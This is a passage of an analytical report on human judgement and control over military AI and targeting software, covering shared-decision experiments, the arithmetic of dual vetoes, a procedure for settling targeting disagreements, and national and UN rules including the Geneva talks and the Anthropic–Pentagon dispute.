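This method can flag a moral problem even when the facts are certain. But the scores come from survey answers, which may be an imperfect guide to what is at stake. In the formula for sending firefighters to find the source of a fire, one known victim adds 3.76 points, but several victims add only 3.26. A military version could similarly give too little weight to a danger that the people surveyed had not thought about.

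### Experiments with shared decisions

Van der Waa and colleagues compared three ways to divide decisions between a person and a machine in a simulated pandemic with too few hospital beds. Seven health professionals first sorted 16 patients alone. They then sorted further groups with a machine that gave advice, one that divided the patients between itself and the professional, and one that made every decision using values the professional had stated beforehand. The machine that divided the patients was supposed to refer the morally difficult ones to the professional, who could overrule its division.

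Five of the seven ranked advice first. Most struggled to keep an overview when they shared the patients with the machine, partly because each bed it assigned left one fewer for their own patients. The same could happen in a headquarters if software sent the only available drone to a routine target just before an officer needed it for a difficult one. So a machine that decides only the easy cases can still limit the options for the hard ones.

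None of the professionals felt that stating their values beforehand gave them control. When the machine decided everything, they did not feel responsible for its decisions, even though it was following their own answers. Commanders who set thresholds months before an operation may feel the same lack of control and responsibility. But the study was small, and everyone tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their views.

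Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 21 people who had no medical training, and varied the order of the three arrangements. A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest when people divided the patients with the machine, and second highest when they received advice. Although the machine had the guidelines built in, it did not comply significantly more often when deciding alone than people did without its help.

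Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, although their compliance with the guidelines did. An operator's sense of control is therefore weak evidence of actual control. Compliance is also an imperfect measure of control, because some participants deliberately broke the guidelines for one patient to keep an intensive care bed free for someone who might need it more. For example, some sent a severely ill but fit person to an ordinary ward.

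In this version, people chose which patients to hand to the machine, so its success does not show that a machine can identify the hard cases. Verhagen and colleagues tested that more directly in an experiment where 72 people each supervised two simulated firefighting robots. One robot referred 71% of decisions to the person and the other 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed the difference.

The more independent robot kept some decisions with a sensitivity score above 4.2, the point at which people in the earlier survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding. By the researchers' standard, a person should have made these decisions, but participants took back only 27% of them. No independent test can show that 4.2 is the right threshold, and most participants were young and highly educated. Still, the result suggests that being able to take back a decision offers limited protection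 if the machine does not flag the decisions a person should make.

People may take more responsibility when their only teammate is a machine than when it is another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people considered a moral failure by a two-member team. Those with an AI teammate gave themselves an average responsibility score of 47.8, compared with 40.8 for those with a human teammate. This is compatible with van der Waa and colleagues' finding, because people may still take less responsibility when the machine leaves them nothing to decide.

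### Whether explanations help

The machines in Van der Waa and colleagues' study gave several kinds of explanation for a decision, such as its confidence level, the facts that had influenced it and the reasons against another option. The professionals said afterwards that the explanations were useful, but they had seldom read them during the task. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Explanations are therefore unlikely to improve human review unless the schedule includes time to read them.

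The information a robot gives also affects how often people take decisions back from it. Verhagen and colleagues' robots always described the situation and its predicted moral sensitivity. Some participants saw only this, some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the sensitivity score, and others also saw the possible consequences of each option. Those who saw the consequences took back more decisions, especially when the more independent robot had kept a highly sensitive one.

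In the command-post example, a list of contributing features might show that a radio mast had raised the score. An explanation of consequences would add that the strike could kill patients if the building were a clinic. This makes the stakes clear but does not help the officer find out whether the building is a clinic, so a useful display would include both the features and the consequences.

Operators who take back more decisions from the machine do not necessarily make better ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the share of victims rescued, although most participants rescued everyone, which left little room for improvement. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand. A military system that had to generate them during an operation might leave out the most important one.

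### What a second veto adds

Giving both the operator and the machine a veto seems cautious, because the machine can prevent an attack but never start one. The second veto adds more protection when the operator and the machine make different mistakes.

Suppose staff propose 1,000 strikes, of which 100 would be unlawful. A person reviewing them alone stops 80 of the unlawful ones, and a machine alone stops 70. If their errors are independent, the person stops 80% of the 30 that the machine misses, or 24, so together they stop 94.

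But the machine's approval may reassure the person. If the person then catches only 30% of the unlawful strikes that the machine missed, they stop 9 of those 30. Together, the person and the machine stop 79, one fewer than the person would have stopped alone.

Each veto also blocks some lawful strikes. If the person and the machine each wrongly block 5% of the 900 lawful strikes, either veto alone would block 45. Two independent vetoes would block about 88, because only 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the lawful strikes would pass both.

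| | Unlawful strikes stopped, out of 100 | Lawful strikes blocked, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 45 |
| Machine alone | 70 | 45 |
| Two independent vetoes | 94 | about 88 |
| Person relies on the machine's approval | 79 | between 45 and 88 |

Giving the operator and the machine independent vetoes prevents 14 more unlawful strikes than leaving the decision to the operator alone, but it also blocks about 43 more lawful ones, or roughly three for each unlawful strike prevented. Whether this is worthwhile is a value judgement. Staff cannot undo an unlawful strike, but they can review a blocked one again unless the target has moved.

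For the pair to do at least as well as the person alone, the person must catch at least ten of the 30 unlawful strikes that the machine misses, or a third. An army could test this by inserting targets known to be unlawful into training exercises and counting how many of them people catch after the machine has approved them.

Hiding the machine's judgement until the operator has decided can reduce over-reliance on the machine. It does not help if both use the same outdated record, because only separate sources can address that problem.

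People might also become less careful because they know a machine will check their work. If the person stopped only 50 unlawful strikes, and the machine then caught 70% of the other 50, together they would stop 85. That is fewer than 94 but still more than the person would stop alone.

### Settling a disagreement about the command post

In the command-post example, the software gives a probability of 0.8 and recommends a strike that would probably kill four of the six civilians nearby. An officer objects, and the commander has an hour to decide. They first need to find out what the disagreement is about, which they can do with two questions:

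1. Would the officer still object if the building were certainly a command post? If so, the disagreement is at least partly about value, such as whether four deaths would be excessive.
2. If not, does the officer accept the software's probability of 0.8? An officer who thinks the true figure is lower disagrees about a fact. One who accepts 0.8 but considers it too low for a strike disagrees about the threshold.

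The threshold also reflects a value, but it needs separate treatment because commanders can set it before the operation, whereas they can judge the harm from a particular strike only when they know who is nearby. Each kind of disagreement then goes to someone with the knowledge or authority to settle it:

| Disagreement | Who settles it | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: is this a command post or a clinic? | Analysts, using a source that the software has not used | Treat the target as unverified and do not strike |
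| Threshold: is a probability of 0.8 high enough? | The commander who set the threshold, with legal advice | Apply the stricter figure |
| Value: would four deaths be excessive? | The commander, or a superior if expected deaths exceed the casualty value | Do not strike, but keep watching |

The software can supply evidence and estimates for any of these decisions, but only people decide the threshold and the value. If the software is allowed to veto and does so, the commander can ask a superior to override the veto and must record the reason. A strike requires explicit approval, so a missed deadline or a lost connection cannot authorise one.

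Holding fire can also lead to deaths, for instance if the command post is directing an attack on a nearby town. Commanders should therefore decide beforehand in which emergencies the officer on the spot may act without waiting for a superior. This exception does not allow anyone to attack an unverified building or cause excessive harm.

Suppose the officer thinks the building is a clinic. The commander sends a drone, which arrives after 25 minutes and films soldiers carrying radio equipment through the door, with no sign of patients. The analysts raise the probability to 0.95, above the commander's threshold of 0.9, which settles the questions of fact and threshold.

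Staff still expect four civilian deaths, one more than the casualty value of three, so the commander sends the footage and the estimate to a superior. The hour ends without a reply, and the commander does not strike but keeps the drone overhead. If the six civilians leave before the superior answers, the expected deaths fall to zero and the commander can decide alone.

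## Rules that require human judgement

In the command-post example, the commander held fire because the army's own orders required a superior's approval. Another army could write orders that let the commander strike. International humanitarian law binds both armies, but the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions do not specify how much of a decision a person must make. Governments have begun to write rules on that point:

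| Rule | Who must follow it | What people must do | Decision support | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US armed forces | Design weapons that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not covered unless it is part of a weapon | The Pentagon's own tests and reviews |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Governments that endorsed it, by promise only | Oversee the riskiest uses and train staff in a system's limits | Covered | No set procedure |
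| Geneva draft on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Still under discussion | Possibly covered if it feeds a weapon | Still under discussion |
| Duty to review new weapons | States that joined Additional Protocol I | Decide before use whether a weapon would break the law | Unclear | Each state reviews itself and need not publish |

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires weapon designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, this judgement can concern how, when, where and why a weapon operates, so a person need not approve each target. A ship's crew may exercise enough judgement by deciding to switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself.

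"Appropriate" is hard to test, but other parts of the directive are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch it off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. This requirement does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but lawyers must still examine the weapon.

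The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon checks its own compliance and can rewrite the text without a vote in Congress. A bigger gap is that software that recommends targets but cannot fire at them does not count as a weapon system under the directive. The senior review would not have caught the mistake in Minab, where people had chosen the missiles' coordinates.

### Voluntary commitments

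The United States promoted similar principles abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. These governments promise to minimise unintended bias, train staff to avoid automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers military AI in general, including targeting software. But it has no legal force and no inspectors, so outsiders would probably learn of a broken promise only from leaks, journalists or the government itself.

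A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has produced further pledges. In 2023, 58 states endorsed the first, and 63 endorsed the second in 2024. After the third summit, in Spain, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China appeared increasingly detached from the process.

The Dutch government launched a Global Commission (GC REAIM) at the first summit, and the commission published its recommendations in *Responsible by Design* (2025). It wants developers to build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, and states to make human control over nuclear weapons legally binding. It also wants engineers to design AI so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Taken alone, that wording could turn operators into moral crumple zones,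 blamed for choices about data and thresholds that people elsewhere usually made. The commission partly guards against this by requiring institutions to give people the training and understanding they need for real oversight.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted "elements" of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

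*Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons* (2024), a working paper submitted by a group of states that included Austria, Canada and Mexico, urged governments to look for bias throughout a weapon's life, from its data to its use. The paper is not binding, and it concerns weapons rather than software that only advises.

The central phrase in the drafts was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines "judgement", which the United States prefers, with "control", which many other states and campaigners wanted. The requirement became weaker as the talks went on. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons that operate without such judgement and control. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2026), still required human judgement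 and control, but Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the text no longer clearly banned weapons that operate without them. The drafters had also deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it.

The phrase also leaves open when a person must exercise judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair asked whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. If they can, a commander who sends drones to attack any tank in a valley for two hours may have met the requirement. If the commander must also be able to respond when a bus of refugees enters the valley, the drones need a working radio link or a much shorter mission.

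The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Korean magazine article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (한겨레21, 2026) reports that wording on human control and protection was dropped after three years of talks. Some references must have survived, because a United Nations transcript records Turkey saying that the report's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards". The phrase is therefore best read as a bargaining position rather than an agreed rule.

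The final definition may cover some decision-support systems. It describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required these components to be "functionally integrated". This would have excluded a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. The new wording might include any sensor or program that can pass a target to an autonomous weapon, even if it has other uses. It would not include software whose recommendations always go to a person who then decides whether to fire.

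The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on a rulebook, and the UN secretary-general wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but opponents including the United States, Russia and Israel kept the members from settling whether the rules would be binding.

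The conference chair said in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that states would start drafting an international instrument, whereas campaigners called the deal a decision to keep talking. Both descriptions fit, because states can draft a text for two years and then fail to adopt it.

### Existing law or a new treaty

States that oppose a treaty argue that humanitarian law already governs every weapon. An attack on civilians is illegal whether a soldier, a drone or a program selected them, so on this view the problem is enforcement, which another treaty might not improve. These states also prefer national policies because experts can adapt them to particular weapons and update them as technology changes. A broad ban could block defensive systems or weapons that spare civilians, and a rival might ignore it.

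Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law was written for human decision-makers and does not cover machines in enough detail. Two governments can promise to obey the law while one requires an hour's review and the other accepts 20 seconds. National policies also allow waivers, and a government that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to use them. A shared limit could reduce that pressure, because each side would give up the same advantage.

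The strongest argument for a treaty is that it could replace vague duties with limits that outsiders can check. In a working paper for the last experts' session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. An inspector could check a weapon's target profiles against that rule far more easily than assess whether its commander showed appropriate judgement. But the rule would not stop an officer from approving a list of names produced by software.

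It is uncertain whether such a treaty would work without the main military powers. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, and supporters could negotiate outside the convention to avoid its consensus rule. States banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. Several states near Russia have since left it because they feel threatened, which suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons might also weaken when its members most wanted to use them.

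### Rules for targeting software

The UN only recently gave decision support its own discussion. Governments and campaigners met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for what *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole. The exchange was informal, so it created no duties. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests it could grow into a permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to write rules together.

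The ICRC wants AI to support human decisions without impairing or replacing them, and names over-reliance on decision support as a particular risk. Human Rights Watch pressed at the June meeting for its proposed moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that the speed and scale of an operation do not exceed what the AI's users can mentally handle.

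A commander who had no time for further checks may say they were not feasible and so not legally required. Human Rights Watch replies that a force cannot choose a fast method and then use the resulting time pressure as an excuse. This is persuasive for a planned opening attack, such as the one on Iran, because the attackers chose the date. It is weaker when the enemy determines the timing, for instance by firing rockets at a town.

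In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the campaign group Article 36 calls for a halt to AI-generated target recommendations until there are international rules, and argues that people should be able to keep their personal data out of targeting systems (Guyot and Moyes, 2026). Such a right would address a real problem with target lists like Lavender's, which reportedly drew on personal data. But it would be hard to enforce in wartime, because armies rarely tell people that they have collected their data.

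In 2025 the British army tested a prototype targeting network, Project ASGARD, at a NATO exercise in Estonia, about four months after signing the contract. Human Rights Watch notes that officials presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A person reportedly still approves each attack, but officials have not ruled out greater autonomy. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not specify how long a person must spend on each target.

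In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write that the new British government has strengthened its commitment to military AI. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) criticises the programme's secrecy and its reliance on private contractors. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) adds that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm, so ministers could not tell whether faster targeting was killing more civilians.

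### What Trump and Xi said about human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

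Without the missing text, "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button. By contrast, when Xi met President Biden in November 2024, both governments published a statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is not binding either, but each government can cite it to the other.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who may set limits

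A supplier can also try to set moral limits on a military system. Anthropic, whose Claude model American forces used in the Iran campaign, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demands to remove its safeguards. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

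One argument for letting suppliers limit how the military uses their models is that developers know how those models fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A company may also decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong, and a contract can impose limits years before a treaty or an act of Congress does.

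The government argues that a contractor should not be able to veto a lawful use, because elected officials, not company executives, answer to the public for how a country fights. There is also a practical danger that a supplier could change or withdraw its model in the middle of an operation.

Each side is more convincing on a different question. Anthropic is well placed to judge whether Claude can tell a combatant from a civilian. It has no special authority to decide whether a machine that could do so reliably should be allowed to kill, which is a value judgement. But if the only limit on the military's use of Claude is that it must be lawful, the Pentagon will usually decide what is lawful, and few outsiders will be able to check. Congress could settle the matter more legitimately than either.

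The courts have dealt mainly with narrower questions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The company sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

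### Weapons reviews and procurement contracts

Phrases such as "appropriate judgement" change what an army does only when someone turns them into requirements that a system can be tested against. A weapons review is one opportunity to do this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. It binds Britain, while the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

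It is unclear how far this duty covers decision support, because a program that ranks targets may not count as a weapon or a means of warfare. Sari thinks the experts' new definition could bring parts of a targeting network under review, though states may not have intended that. An army could simply choose to review any software that influences whom it attacks. For the software in the command-post example, reviewers might translate the general wording like this:

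| General wording | Requirement that a test can fail |
|---|---|
| People exercise appropriate judgement | In exercises, officers miss fewer than 1 in 100 false targets that the software has recommended |
| Operators understand the system's limits | Before each shift, operators correctly name the building types it most often confuses |
| Results are traceable | Staff can find the source and date of every item behind a recommendation within an hour |
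| The system is reliable | Its false-alarm rate stays below a set limit in every district, not just on average |

The first requirement needs a large test. If officers reject all 30 planted targets in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 10%, because people who miss one in ten would pass about 4% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that officers miss fewer than 1 in 100, testers would need about 300 planted targets and no misses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The officers must also work at the pace they would face in war, because passing with half an hour for each target doesn't show that they could pass with 20 seconds.

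A procurement contract can then enforce these requirements by letting the buyer withhold payment if the system fails and demand access to test results, logs and warnings about known faults. The buyer has the most power to negotiate these terms before it signs. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, recommends that states check whether they can audit a system, how they will learn of incidents and how they will retire it safely. She also warns that buying AI can make a state dependent on its supplier. A small country that cannot inspect or retrain its targeting software may have to accept the thresholds another country's engineers chose.

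Contracts also have to cover updates. If a supplier replaces the model a month after the review, officers may be relying on a system that nobody has tested with them. The contract could forbid any change to the reviewed version until the army has repeated the tests. Such a clause could also have eased the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation, although it would not have settled whether the Pentagon could use Claude in an autonomous weapon.
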